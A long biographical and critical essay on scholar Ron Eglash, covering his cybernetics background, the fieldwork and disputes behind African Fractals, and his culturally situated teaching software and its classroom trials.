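# The career of Ron Eglash, from African fractals to community-owned AI

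## Education and early career, 1981 to 1999

Ron Eglash is an American scholar of cybernetics, mathematics and culture. He is best known for *African Fractals* (1999), a book about geometric patterns in African design. He has since made software that teaches mathematics and computing through crafts such as braiding and weaving, and has developed an economic theory called generative justice. He became a professor at the University of Michigan in 2018 and, according to his homepage, is now director of the Center for Generative Justice. Since 2019, much of his published work has been about artificial intelligence.

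Eglash's work on African design is connected to AI in two ways. The first is economic. The Center for Generative Justice's *Introduction* defines generative justice as the right of people who create value to set the conditions in which they produce it and to share directly in its benefits. Automation affects both, and the earliest AI papers in the center's publication list, from 2019, concern ways for craft workers and intelligent machines to work together. The second connection goes back to his first degree, in cybernetics, one of the fields out of which AI grew. He was writing about neural networks a year before *African Fractals* came out.

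### Cybernetics at UCLA

According to Eglash's *Curriculum Vita*, he earned a bachelor's degree in cybernetics at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1981 and a master's in systems engineering there in 1983. The University of Michigan's profile traces his choice of subject to his childhood in 1960s California, among bohemian scientists and social activists.

Cybernetics is the study of feedback, control and communication in machines, living things and societies. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. Sweating cools the body through a similar loop. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field, and its founders met in the 1940s at the Macy conferences, originally titled "Circular causal feedback mechanisms". In *Cultural Cybernetics*, a talk from 2000, Eglash calls information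 the field's common language because it lets researchers apply a description of an animal to a machine or a society.

Feedback is a form of recursion, a more general idea that runs through all of Eglash's work. Recursion is a process whose output becomes its next input. For example, starting with 1 and repeatedly doubling the result gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Eglash's favourite social example comes from the anthropologist Margaret Mead, an early member of the cybernetics circle. At the founding of a society for general systems theory, Mead proposed that the members use their theory to decide the society's size and kind. By her own account, they "slapped [her] down without mercy" because they thought it silly to apply the theory to itself.

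By 1981 cybernetics was already an unusual subject for a degree. The web notebook *Cybernetics* (1996) describes it as a science that dissolved into others, after helping to start cognitive science and spreading perhaps a dozen useful ideas. It attributes this to the subject itself, because a general theory of machines turns out to be the same as dynamics or the theory of computation, with little left over. Eglash's explanation is more political. He argues that the field split in the 1950s between Wiener, who wrote to the head of the car workers' union to warn of coming automation, and John von Neumann, who had influence with the military and industry. Von Neumann's side favoured centralised computing and won mainstream support, while the decentralists came to look like cranks.

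Eglash admires Wiener but calls the central political hope of Wiener's followers "fundamentally flawed". They believed that decentralised computing and decentralised social authority would reinforce each other. Eglash argues that a flexible network serves global capitalism as readily as it serves anyone resisting it, so a technology's structure does not determine whose interests it serves.

After his master's degree, Eglash worked from 1983 to 1984 as a human factors software engineer at the chip maker National Semiconductor in Santa Clara, California. Human factors engineering is the design of machines to suit the people who use them. The National Semiconductor job was his only one in industry before he went back to university.

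### Santa Cruz and Donna Haraway

Eglash received his doctorate in 1992 from History of Consciousness, an interdisciplinary humanities programme at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that combines philosophy, history, political theory and the study of science. He worked as a teaching assistant in humanities and anthropology from 1986 until he finished.

His adviser was Donna Haraway, a historian of science who had trained as a biologist and was famous for her essay on the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine. She told him to "stay in touch with your inner scientist". This encouraged him to begin examining aerial photographs of African villages for fractal patterns.

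Haraway's influence on Eglash is clearest in the 2000 talk, which draws on her essay "Situated Knowledges". Scholars of science had come to treat scientific results as products of society. Eglash says that this view, taken far enough, gives nature no role and makes every claim a matter of opinion. Haraway instead accepted that all knowledge comes from a particular place, but held that the non-human world still limits what people can claim. Eglash's version is "multiple objectivity", the idea that there can be more than one sound account of a thing, provided that each could turn out to be false. He sharply criticized the philosopher Sandra Harding, who in his view had turned Haraway's idea into a fixed formula about race, class and gender. Harding's model case was a sociologist's caring relation to the women she studied, and Eglash objected that a physicist or a mathematician could not learn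 from it what to do differently.

Santa Cruz also appealed to someone with his background because of its work on chaos and fractals. A group of young physicists there, the "chaos cabal" of Rob Shaw, James Crutchfield, Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard, had done some of the founding work on chaos theory. The mathematician Heinz-Otto Peitgen taught a course on fractal geometry.

A fractal is a shape whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A simple one starts as a straight line. Replacing the middle third with two sides of a small triangle leaves four shorter lines. The same step is then repeated on each of those, on each of the sixteen that result, and so on. The procedure is recursive because each drawing is the starting point for the next. The finished curve consists of four copies of itself, each a third of the size. Mathematicians measure such a shape by its fractal dimension,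 which here is log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26, between the dimension of a line (1) and that of a filled surface (2).

### Analogue and digital

Most of Eglash's early papers rely on a distinction between digital and analogue representation, which he explains most fully in *Cybernetics and American Youth Subculture* (1998). A digital representation uses physically arbitrary symbols that need a code table or dictionary to interpret, as Morse code and words do. The word "loud", for example, is no louder than the word "quiet". In an analogue representation, the signal changes in proportion to the thing it represents, as when a voice rises with the speaker's anger.

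Eglash distinguishes digital from analogue systems by how they work. Digital systems run on grammar and symbolic logic, while analogue systems run on physical dynamics such as feedback and resonance. He thinks the common explanation, that digital systems change in separate steps and analogue ones change smoothly, is misleading because an analogue signal can also move in steps.

His first listed publication, "The cybernetics of cetacea", appeared in 1984 in the journal *Investigations on Cetacea*. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, another founder of cybernetics, had already studied communication in dolphins, which are cetacea, as are whales and porpoises. Their calls pose the analogue-digital problem in a pure form, because a listener who doesn't know what the calls mean has only the sound to go on. Eglash's web page on communication studies lists the paper alongside one from 1993, "Inferring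 representation type from spectral estimates of fractal dimension in communication waveforms".

The title is less obscure than it looks. The "representation type" is analogue or digital, and the idea is to work out which from the shape of the wave. The measuring goes as follows. Break a recording down into its frequencies. In many natural signals the power falls as the frequency f rises, roughly in proportion to 1/f^β, where the exponent β says how steep the fall is. If the signal is self-affine, meaning that a short stretch of it, suitably rescaled, has the same statistics as a long one, then the exponent yields the fractal dimension of its graph:

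D = (5 − β) / 2, for β between 1 and 3.

A random walk has β = 2 and therefore D = 1.5. A smoother signal has a larger β and a dimension closer to 1. Researchers still use the technique. In *Fractal Dimension of Self-Affine Signals*, Krakovská and Krakovská (2016) tried spectral decay as one of four ways to estimate the dimension.

Inferring the type of representation from the dimension requires more care. An analogue signal takes its shape from its message, so a message with structure on many time scales should leave that structure in the wave, whereas arbitrary symbols need not. Such structure seems a reasonable clue to the type of representation, but it cannot show whether there is a message at all, since river levels also have spectra of this kind and represent nothing.

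Eglash drew a larger conclusion in the 1998 paper, that analogue signals can express recursive complexity as well as any symbolic code can. He differed both from theorists of language who had given digital symbols a special status and from scientists of the 1970s and 1980s who had claimed that analogue machines could outdo digital ones. A. K. Dewdney announced an analogue machine that beat the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. When Eglash wrote to ask for the details, Dewdney answered that the notes were "buried somewhere" in his files. Researchers at Princeton had described an analogue device that would quickly solve a problem from the hard class called NP-complete, but Lee Rubel disproved their claim in 1989. Eglash adds that no digital machine could do this, but nobody has proved that, and a proof would settle the P versus NP question. He based his view that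 analogue and digital computation are equals on the 1989 theory of Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale, which places limits on analogue computation that match those of the Turing machine.

If analogue forms can hold as much complexity as written symbols, then so can a wall, a braid or a street plan, and the lack of a written mathematics is little guide to how complex a people's ideas are. Eglash applied this argument to Africa in "African influences in cybernetics", a chapter in *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995). According to *Africa*, a web summary of the chapter, he treated African material culture as analogue representation and took scaling patterns in architecture as his example. He also wrote about the binary coding in traditional African knowledge systems, which he compared with that of modern computer networks, in a short essay put online by the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a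 British theory group. On this account African traditions had both kinds of representation, contrary to the old idea of Africa as the continent of rhythm and feeling, with the symbols left to Europe.

### Hippies, punks and neural networks

The 1998 paper also contains Eglash's most ambitious early argument and his first long treatment of AI. He maps the information sciences on two axes, one running from digital to analogue and the other from top-down hierarchy to recursion, where information builds up from below. He then follows science and youth culture across the map from 1967 to 1977 to 1987.

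Around 1967, money and prestige went to digital hierarchies. Their symbol in AI was *Perceptrons*, in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that certain networks of simple units could not recognise certain patterns. Eglash says the book was extremely damaging to decentralised machine intelligence. Meanwhile, the counterculture wore paisleys within paisleys, an analogue, recursive style opposed to the square typeface of the IBM punched card.

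By 1977, he argues, the two sides had switched positions. Scientists were taking up chaos theory and decentralised computing, and an extra layer between a network's input and output turned out to remove the limits that Minsky and Papert had found. Young people had embraced the artificial. Hip-hop DJs cut records into fragments, breakdancers imitated robots, and punks wore plastic. A truce came around 1987. Minsky proposed neural networks as the individual "agents" of an AI system, governed by centralised digital programs, and New Age shops sold crystals still set in rough rock, which combined order and chaos.

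The part of Eglash's argument about the 1960s has real evidence behind it. The systems theorist Kenneth Boulding's house was a meeting place for the organisers of Students for a Democratic Society, the main student movement of the American left. The mathematician Ralph Abraham told Eglash that the Berkeley mathematics department had divided into right and left along the same line as linear and nonlinear. Eglash also has a good argument against the common explanation that cheap digital computers brought about chaos theory, because several of the pioneers, including the Santa Cruz group, worked on analogue machines.

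The argument about the later periods is much weaker. Eglash says that the simultaneous changes suggest influence ran both ways, but he names no one who carried ideas between the Bronx and the neural network laboratories, and the changes could have been unrelated. He concedes that he chose the three years arbitrarily, and because he was free to choose both dates and examples, he was likely to find some pattern. The paper is more convincing as a history of how engineers' politics and technical tastes went together than as a theory of punk.

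### Oregon State and Ohio State

After his doctorate, Eglash stayed at Santa Cruz for a year as a lecturer, then spent 1993 to 1994 in Senegal on a Fulbright fellowship, doing the fieldwork for his book. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Oregon State University's Center for the Humanities (1994 to 1995) and a lectureship in comparative studies at Ohio State University (1995 to 1998).

Eglash's courses at Ohio State included "Cultures of Computing", "Feminist Approaches to Science and Technology" and, for biomedical engineers, "Complex Systems". In 1997 he won a $48,000 grant to widen access to technology in poor neighbourhoods of Columbus, and shared in an $80,000 grant from Honda for a project on simulating vehicles.

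During these years Eglash's publications moved toward ethnomathematics, the study of mathematical ideas in the practices of particular cultures. For example, if one drummer repeats a three-beat figure while another repeats a four-beat figure, they return to the start together every twelve beats, the least common multiple of three and four. An ethnomathematician wants to know how the drummers themselves understand this pattern, including whether they count it, teach it or plan around it. The main difficulty is distinguishing the drummers' mathematics from the visitor's, a problem Eglash took up in 1997 in "When math worlds collide: intention and invention in ethnomathematics". That year he also published an article on recursion in the sand divination of the Bamana people of West Africa, and in 1998 he spoke to the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics about geometry in African American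 hairstyles. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, hired him as an assistant professor in 1999, the year *African Fractals* appeared.

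## African Fractals, the fieldwork and the book

Eglash's research on African settlements started in the 1980s with the contrast between older villages and the rigid grids of housing that modernisation programmes were building in their place. The older villages had grown without a central plan and, according to an account the American Physical Society published in 2000, gave women more social control. Eglash scanned aerial photographs of these villages into a computer, and the analysis showed that their layouts had a fractal structure. In June 1989 he and Peter Broadwell, a computer programmer, published a short article, "Fractal geometry in traditional African architecture", in *Dynamics Newsletter*.

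According to Ohio State University's *Fractals provide unusual theme in much African culture and art* (1999), Eglash at first attributed the fractal patterns to unconscious social dynamics. He changed his mind in the field. During the Fulbright period he worked in Senegal, Cameroon, Mali, Burkina Faso, Benin and Ghana. One of his sponsors, the Senegalese physicist Christian Sina Diatta, was enthusiastic about the idea of indigenous fractals, and in 1994 the two published a paper with Nfally Badiane on the material culture of the Jola people.

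### How the models work

In *African Fractals*, Eglash starts from a seed, a small drawing made of two kinds of line. The computer replaces every "active" line with a shrunken copy of the whole seed and leaves the "passive" lines alone. It then does the same to the new drawing, usually for three or four rounds in all. Eglash compares the result with an aerial photograph or an architect's plan, then asks the people who build and live there what they intended.

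Some comparisons also use the fractal dimension. If a shape consists of N copies of itself, each r times the size of the whole, its similarity dimension is

D = log N / log(1/r).

A line is made up of three copies of itself at one-third scale, so the formula gives it a dimension of 1. A square is made up of nine such copies, so its dimension is 2. For the triangular curve described earlier, N is 4 and r is 1/3, which gives a dimension of about 1.26.

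Real villages don't contain exact copies to count, so Eglash estimated their fractal dimensions in other ways. Bangura (2000), who reviewed the book for the *Nexus Network Journal*, describes two. For a black-and-white plan of Mokoulek, in Cameroon, Eglash measured the lines with shorter and shorter rulers. For a grey aerial photograph of Labbezanga, in Mali, he used a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into its frequencies, much as he had with sound recordings.

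In the book's explanation of the ruler method, Eglash mistakenly equates the dimension with the slope of a graph of measured length against ruler size. When the ruler shrinks to a third of its size, the triangular curve's measured length grows by a factor of only 4/3, which gives a slope of 0.26 on logarithmic axes. The dimension of 1.26 comes from the number of ruler steps, which grows fourfold.

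More importantly, two shapes can have the same dimension and different origins. The book lists the coast of Great Britain, which nobody designed, at 1.25, almost the same as the triangular curve. The dimension measures only how crinkled a shape is. A good visual match proves little more, because the modeller chooses the seed and decides which lines are active. The case for deliberate design therefore depends mostly on the last step, asking the makers.

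### A palace in Cameroon

Eglash carried out the whole procedure at Logone-Birni, a town of the Kotoko people in northern Cameroon. The Kotoko build huge rectangular clay compounds and extend them by adding new enclosures. A new enclosure often takes in the walls of two or more earlier ones, so the rectangles get larger toward the outside. The largest compound is the palace of the chief, or Miarre. Eglash's seed was a single rectangle with active and passive stretches on every side. After one replacement, small rectangles appear along the sides of the large one, and further replacements produce rectangles in roughly the same range of sizes as those in the palace.

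He visited in the summer of 1993, and the Miarre let him climb onto the palace roof to take photographs. The men told him that a father likes his sons to live next to him, so families build onto the father's house. The families had also needed walls against raiders from the north. When they outgrew a wall, they turned it into housing and built a larger one around it. The women, who were much less interested in lineage or war, talked about the waterproof finish they made for courtyards and inner rooms by smoothing wet clay with stones and coating it with plant resin.

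The men's account explains each addition without requiring anyone to have had the overall pattern in mind, and the nesting could simply be what many additions look like from the air. Eglash's better evidence that the Kotoko were aware of the pattern is the *guti*, a royal emblem they paint on the palace walls. Its central motif is a rectangle inside a rectangle inside a rectangle. The route to the throne is a rectangular spiral, and visitors must behave more politely at each smaller scale, until they arrive barefoot and speak with great formality. The Kotoko had clearly noticed the nesting and found a use for it. It is harder to say whether they thought of it as recursive, since a painter can put one rectangle inside another without applying a rule to its own result.

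The layout of Mokoulek, a settlement of the Mofou people, comes closer to following an explicit rule. Its stone enclosures contain spirals of round granaries. The chief told Eglash in 1994 that the design starts from a precise knowledge of the harvest. The builders convert its volume into a number of granaries, then arrange these in spirals. Eglash admits that he fitted his computer model by eye, a less exact method. The model also fills some circles that are empty on the plan, or leaves out others, so fractals don't account for the whole layout.

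### Bamana sand divination

The Bamana diviners Eglash met in Dakar carried out their rule in the sand, whereas a visitor to a building has to infer the rule from the result. He said in a later talk that he had to sleep beside a kola nut and give alms to seven lepers before the diviners would teach him.

The diviner quickly makes four rows of dashes without counting them, then pairs off the dashes in each row. If one dash is left over, the row is odd and gets a single stroke; otherwise it is even and gets two. With odd written as 1 and even as 0, the four rows make a figure such as 1011. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible figures, and each has a meaning.

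The diviner makes further figures by combining two existing ones, row by row. Two odds or two evens make an even, while an odd and an even make an odd. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 2, because it keeps only the remainder after division by 2. For example:

1011 + 0010 = 1001.

The third row changes to 0 because 1 + 1 = 2, which is even. The procedure is recursive because the new figure can go back into it. In *Bamana Sand Divination*, Eglash (1997) relates this recursion to recursion in modern mathematics and to the term's use in anthropology, where researchers make their own methods part of what they study.

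In the book he also compares the divination to a shift register, a device that computers use to produce numbers that look random. It holds a row of binary digits, moves them along one place at each step, and fills the gap with the sum, modulo 2, of certain digits. If it adds the right digits, a four-digit register runs through all fifteen figures other than 0000 before it repeats. The comparison holds for the addition, but feeding the Bamana figures back in the simplest way, by always adding the last two, gives a sequence that repeats every three figures, whichever two it starts with. For example, 1011 and 0010 give 1001, then 1011 and 0010 again.

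Much more of the variety comes from the uncounted dashes and from the way diviners arrange the figures. Bamana divination is a form of geomancy. In the layout common to Arabic and European geomancy, the diviner makes four figures and reads across their rows to get four more. The diviner then adds the eight in pairs, and keeps adding the results in pairs until one figure remains. Each original mark enters that last sum twice, so the final figure always has an even number of single strokes. Only eight of the sixteen figures meet that condition, so if any of the other eight appears, the diviner has made a mistake.

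### The dispute over intention

The main objection to *African Fractals* is that Eglash was reading modern mathematics into designs whose makers did not have it in mind. His own findings partly support this. He looked for five components of fractal geometry in African knowledge: recursion, scaling, self-similarity, infinity and fractional dimension. He found the first four but no quantitative measure of dimension, so at least the formula for dimension came entirely from the observer.

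In his reply, Eglash ranks patterns on a scale of intention. At the bottom are patterns that nobody planned, such as the chambers within chambers that termites build and the fractal spread of London's suburbs. He doesn't count these as mathematical knowledge. The next level is designs that people make on purpose but without stated rules. Eglash spent several weeks in Dakar asking about fractal patterns in fabric and jewellery, and people insisted so firmly that these were "just for looks" that he would have distrusted any other answer. He speaks of mathematics only where makers have explicit rules or names for the patterns, and he places abstract theory at the top.

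Eglash (1997), in *When Math Worlds Collide*, argues that researchers can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking possible intention. His example is a 1974 study of mud terraces in Ecuador by the anthropologist Koloseike. Koloseike had never seen anyone build a terrace or heard anyone talk about building one, and people dug rain shelters into the terrace faces without worrying about weakening them. He concluded that the terraces were an accidental result of farming and erosion, and made a mathematical model of their growth. Eglash doesn't dispute the model, but he objects that Koloseike thought of intention as one person finishing a project on time and never considered a plan that a community might carry out over generations.

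That complaint is reasonable, but allowing collective intention is dangerous. If a group can intend a pattern that none of its members ever describes, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that the pattern was intended. The cases are most persuasive when the players or builders can tell a visitor what they are doing.

Owari is a Ghanaian board game in which players scoop the seeds out of one cup and drop them one by one into the cups that follow. Players have noticed that a row of 4, 3, 2 and 1 seeds reproduces itself. Scooping the 4 adds a seed to each of the next four cups, which then hold 4, 3, 2 and 1, one place further on. Players call this a "marching group" and use it to win. Eglash added that the pattern is stable only when the total number of seeds is triangular, such as 1, 3, 6 or 10. Four seeds, for instance, go from 2-1-1 to 2-2 to 3-1 and back to 2-1-1.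 He also treats the board as a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change by fixed rules. The example is convincing partly because it is so easy to separate the players' discovery of the self-copying pattern from Eglash's use of cellular automata to describe it.

In the 1997 paper he accepts that the separation isn't always possible. The Chokwe people of Angola make sand drawings, called *lusona*, without lifting the finger or retracing a line. They taught increasingly complex ones as part of initiation. The mathematician Paulus Gerdes analysed them as "recursively generated Eulerian paths", a category that Western mathematics did not have before. Eglash saw this as a hybrid that Gerdes and the Chokwe created together. That seems a better answer to the objection than insisting every concept was already there.

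### Designs from other continents

Eglash also replies by comparing African settlements with those of other societies. If all non-Western societies, or all stateless societies, built fractal settlements, the pattern would not be especially African. He cites the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a theory is only good if its author has tried to make it fail, and looks for counterexamples.

Eglash found few fractals in the Americas. Pueblo Bonito in New Mexico is rectangular at the smallest scale and circular at the largest, so the same shape does not recur. The earthworks at Poverty Point, Louisiana, are concentric, but he does not count them as fractal because the rings are evenly spaced around one centre. He does count the carvings of the Pacific Northwest, Māori spirals, some Celtic knots and the temples of southern India. He concludes that African settlements are fractal because fractals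 are a common design theme in African cultures.

Eglash's comparison shows that not every village looks fractal from the air. It does not establish how much more common fractals are in Africa, because he chose examples rather than counting fractals in a sample. He also applies his standard unevenly, treating the Kotoko emblem much more generously than the concentric designs of Louisiana, although it too consists of nested rectangles. He suggests, on very thin evidence, that southern India's Dravidian culture has African roots, which would turn an exception to his argument into possible support for it.

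Rauff (1999), reviewing the book in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, thought this chapter the weakest. Eglash attributes the Mexican city of Teotihuacan to the Maya, which archaeologists generally do not accept. He also credits the mathematician Marcia Ascher with analysing sand drawings by the Warlpiri of Australia, when she had in fact analysed those of the Malekula in the South Pacific. Eglash had correctly named the Malekula in his 1997 paper.

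The settlements nevertheless convinced Rauff, who considered it "undeniably established" that African fractals exist and that people produced them intentionally and by algorithm. He particularly admired the discussion of straw windscreens in the Sahel, whose makers vary the spacing to keep out the most dust for the least work and material. He complained about details and the later chapters, noting that the shift-register figure had wrong and missing entries and that Eglash had confused the theory of computation with the study of chaotic systems.

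Bangura went much further and predicted that people would regard it as one of the century's greatest books on African studies. But he reasonably asked what is special about African cities if all cities are fractal, as some scholars hold, and over how many scales the similarity extends. To the first question, Eglash can answer that Europeans planned their street grids but not their sprawl. The second is more awkward for him. In Nankani homes, he follows nested circles from a compound 20 metres across down to a calabash of 0.2 metres and counts three orders of magnitude, but a factor of 100 is only two.

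### From divination to binary code

Eglash's most famous claim is that geomancy passed from Africa through the Islamic world into Spain, and from there to the German mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who turned its single and double strokes into the ones and zeros of binary arithmetic. In a 2007 talk, he argued that this influence continued through George Boole's algebra of logic to the computer, and concluded that every digital circuit began in Africa.

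The passage into Spain is well documented. Hugo of Santalla translated Arabic geomancy into Latin there in the twelfth century. The African origin is much less certain. Arabic writers called the practice "the science of sand", and most historians of geomancy derive the West African forms from the Arabic one. Van Binsbergen (2004), in *Board-games and divination in global cultural history*, places it in a history that covers Asia as well as Africa. The surviving West African texts also have a strong Islamic character. Ngom, Diakite and colleagues (2022), in *Divination with Sand*, translated a manuscript in Mandinka, a language related to Bamana, that opens in the name of God and names its signs after Joseph and Adam. The manuscript shows how thoroughly Islam and sand divination had mixed, but not which people invented the figures.

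Eglash's argument for Africa is that calculating by twos was common there, as in the ancient Egyptian method of multiplying by repeated doubling, whereas Arabs and Europeans counted by tens. But people who count by tens can still sort marks into odd and even. The ancient Chinese used base ten, as Eglash himself notes, yet they used a similar two-way division in the *I Ching*, whose hexagrams are stacks of six whole or broken lines.

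The link to Leibniz is the weakest. He may well have known about geomancy, which was familiar to educated Europeans, but his 1679 manuscript on binary arithmetic treats binary as a way of writing numbers. In the earlier example, 1011 and 0010 are eleven and two as binary numbers, and their sum is 1101, or thirteen, because the two 1s in the third column carry a 1 into the second. The diviner's answer is 1001, because geomancy has no carrying or place value. When Leibniz published his system in 1703, he chose the Chinese hexagrams as its ancient forerunner. The missionary Joachim Bouvet had brought them to his attention after Leibniz had worked out the arithmetic. Thomas Harriot had also written numbers in binary in England, decades before Leibniz.

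So the Bamana were doing addition modulo 2, an operation in every modern computer, but there is no good evidence that its use in computers came from them. Rauff had similar doubts about another of the book's genealogies, in which Georg Cantor, who devised one of the first mathematical fractals, got the idea from the design on an Egyptian column.

### Readers and audiences

The book reached readers beyond mathematicians. Eglash's *Reviews and Awards for African Fractals* lists coverage in the *New York Times*, *Science News* and the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, and the Benjamin Banneker Network made it book of the month in April 2001. Bangura was writing his own *Chaos Theory and African Fractals*, and teachers became interested in simulating the designs in class. In 2005 Eglash wrote about African urban fractals for the French magazine *Pour la Science*, and in 2012 he guest-edited an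 issue of *Critical Interventions* on "Fractals in Global Africa".

Eglash's talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Arusha, Tanzania, in June 2007 brought his work to a far larger audience. The talk moves quickly from the aerial photographs to the windscreens and the diviners. It includes the story about Leibniz without the doubts historians would raise, so many people are most familiar with the least well-supported part of his research.

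The last chapter of *African Fractals* covers fractal designs that architects in Senegal, Mali and Zambia had proposed before the book appeared. The book gave this work a common name and a mathematical vocabulary, and Eglash later presented the same examples to architects in Lisbon, in an essay for a 2011 collection on open-source building. The closest parallel in fiction is *Binti* (2015), a novella by the Nigerian-American writer Nnedi Okorafor. Its heroine is a gifted Himba mathematician who wears her family's history braided into her hair, in a code of triangles that her father designed.

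## Teaching software and generative justice at Rensselaer, 1999 to 2018

Eglash spent nineteen years at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the department of science and technology studies, where researchers examine how science and society affect each other. He became an associate professor in 2003 and a full professor in 2010. His main project there was his teaching software.

Eglash's first idea was to use fractal models of African artefacts. Babbitt, Lyles and Eglash (2012), in *From Ethnomathematics to Ethnocomputing*, recall that some African American students hesitated over what were, for them, "dusty museum objects". Teachers in inner-city schools told the group that cornrows got the most attention. These braids, which lie flat against the scalp, have African roots but were also part of the students' own lives, so Eglash made them the subject of his first program, Cornrow Curves.

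By 2006 he had eleven such programs, which he calls Culturally Situated Design Tools (CSDTs). They are free on the web. Students use them to simulate Navajo rugs, Shoshone-Bannock beadwork, Latin percussion and other cultural designs while learning the mathematics and computing involved.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much of this. In 2001 it gave Eglash $543,013 to test whether the tools could help recruit under-represented minorities into information technology. Grants of $319,196 in 2007 and $177,179 in 2008 followed, the second for work with the Boys and Girls Clubs of America. The two largest grants were $2.85 million in 2009, for graduate students to combine research with school teaching, and $2.5 million in 2016, for teaching computing and science together through cultural topics. The five grants total about $6.4 million.

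### Audrey Bennett and the other collaborators

Eglash's closest collaborator was Audrey Bennett, a design scholar and fellow Rensselaer professor who studies how images can communicate across cultures. They may have worked together as early as 2002, when Eglash shared a $50,000 university grant for a "virtual design studio". The two later wrote a chapter about the studio with the computer scientist Mukkai Krishnamoorthy. Bennett was also lead author of a 2006 chapter on AIDS-awareness posters in Kenya, which treated the posters' audience as co-designers.

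Bennett's main contribution to the theory behind the software was "design agency". In *Teaching with Hidden Capital* (2009), Eglash and Bennett used this idea to describe how African American children's creative work with Cornrow Curves became part of working out who they were. They also proposed that disadvantaged groups have hidden "computational capital", knowledge in their cultural practices that could help them with computing if a teacher or program drew it out. *Computing for generative justice* (Eglash, 2021) cites a 2016 paper by Bennett for the related term "heritage algorithm", a step-by-step procedure embedded in a traditional craft.

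Krishnamoorthy worked with Eglash on extending the tools from mathematics to computing. McCloskey (2007) reported on the project in *RPI Prof Develops Culture-Based Web Teaching Tools* when the NSF funded it. William Babbitt and Michael Lachney were Eglash's doctoral students. Babbitt was first author of the chapter on the programmable version of the tools and of a paper, co-written with Lachney, on the tools' trial in Ghana. Lachney was later lead author of a paper on African American cosmetology as a link between computing lessons and community wealth.

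### How Cornrow Curves works

The program starts with one Y-shaped plait. It copies the plait, then moves the copy along, rotates it and changes its size. It repeats these steps with each new copy until the braid has as many plaits as the student asked for. The student controls the steps by typing in numbers, and usually tries to match a photograph of a real hairstyle.

For example, suppose a student chooses twenty plaits, a scaling of 90% and a rotation of 5 degrees. The second plait is 90% of the size of the first, and the third is 90% of that, or 81%. The size of plait n, as a fraction of the first, is

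0.9^(n − 1).

The twentieth plait is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%, of the size of the first, and it has turned through 19 × 5 = 95 degrees. If the plaits lie end to end, the whole braid is about 8.8 times as long as its first plait, and it will never reach ten times, however many more the student adds.

In the original version, students saw only the boxes for the numbers, not the procedure that used them. Babbitt and colleagues describe a later version in which students build the procedure themselves by dragging blocks of code. One block sets a counter to 1, and another repeats the steps inside it while the counter is below 20. This makes nineteen copies of the first plait, for a total of twenty.

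The group tried this version with a seventh-grade science club at a school where 72% of pupils qualified for free lunch. A boy they call Tomas put the "duplicate" block before the loop instead of inside it, so the program made only one copy. He found the mistake himself. A girl they call Zahira placed every plait by hand until she asked, "how do you make it do the curve on its own?" She had a working loop by the end of the hour-long session. The session shows how the software can make a student want to learn the next idea, though the observer had picked cooperative pupils from a club they had chosen to join.

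Eglash and his colleagues call this approach ethnocomputing, the study of computational ideas in cultural practices and their use in teaching and design. They began developing each tool by interviewing artisans. When they asked a Navajo weaver why one angle was so common in her rugs, she explained that other angles gave a more jagged edge. Programmers call the same problem aliasing, the staircase effect on slanted lines in early computer graphics.

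The artisans' method could also improve the software. *Mod#3-Post #4*, a web summary of the group's 2006 paper, describes a bead program whose standard graphics algorithm drew triangles with uneven steps. Shoshone-Bannock beadworkers make theirs with even steps, so the group wrote a second tool that followed their method and kept both for students to compare. Members of the Ute community objected to the black beads, which they considered a sign of bad luck, so the group replaced the fixed colours with a colour mixer.

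Some critics complain that ethnomathematicians add too much outside mathematics to artefacts. Babbitt and colleagues answer that they had the opposite problem of deciding what to leave out. A Navajo weaver also has to avoid slack and hide the ends of threads, and simulating all of that would obscure the lesson. This is a fair account of how teaching software is made, but it does not settle the older dispute over what the artisans had in mind.

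### Classroom evaluations

The best-known early results appeared in *American Anthropologist* in June 2006, in a paper by Eglash, Bennett and three others. Rensselaer's *Math Lessons Get a Makeover* (2006) reports that students, 83% of them from under-represented minorities, used the tools for two hours a day over two weeks. Their attitudes towards computers improved significantly compared with those of 175 randomly selected students who had not used the tools. Two teachers with mostly Latin American students also found that classes using the tools had significantly better mathematics scores than classes without them. The attitude survey cannot separate the effect of the cultural content from that of two weeks of extra computing.

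Linda Rodrigues ran a trial at a Northern California high school in 2004 and 2005, and her report is on the CSDT website. She compared two classes of students who had already failed pre-algebra. In the autumn, one class did extra work with the beadwork and graffiti tools, and its average test score rose by 3.65 percentage points, compared with 1.04 in the other. Both classes used the tools in the spring. She reported whole-year gains of about 20 points for the first class and 5 for the second. But her tables of individual scores show gains of about 13 and 14 points for the students who took both tests, so the large difference seems to be an arithmetical error. Many students also dropped out or missed the final test.

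A much better study, *Fractal Simulations of African Design in Pre-College Computing Education* (Eglash, Krishnamoorthy, Sanchez and Woodbridge, 2011), compared two tenth-grade computing classes at one New York City school. Both had the same teacher and spent six days on fractals. One class used the African Fractals tool, in which students draw their own seed shapes for models like those in Eglash's book. The other used a popular website with interactive fractals but no cultural content or design activities. After absences, the first class had 15 students and the second had 19.

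The two classes did not differ significantly beforehand. Afterwards, the African Fractals class averaged 14 points higher on a 36-point test of fractal mathematics and computing. It also did better on a survey of attitudes to computers, and both differences were significant at the .001 level.

This is a very large gain, but the cultural content may not have caused it. Only the African Fractals class could change the seed shapes, and the researchers think this is probably why its students drew the stages of a fractal more accurately. They credit the African material more directly for the students' better definitions of recursion. A follow-up test could give both classes the same editable software, with African designs in only one version. The researchers also wrote the mathematics test, and one question asked for an example of fractals in culture, which gave the African Fractals class an advantage.

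In Ghana, Babbitt, Lachney and colleagues (2015) came closer to a proper experiment in *Adinkra Mathematics*. They used a random number table to divide junior high school students into two groups of ten, though one student later dropped out. Both groups learned about logarithmic spirals through lectures and software. One group used GeoGebra, a general mathematics program, and the other used software to simulate adinkra, the symbols that Ghanaian artisans stamp on cloth. The adinkra group scored 45.2 on average and the GeoGebra group 13.9, a difference again significant at the .001 level.

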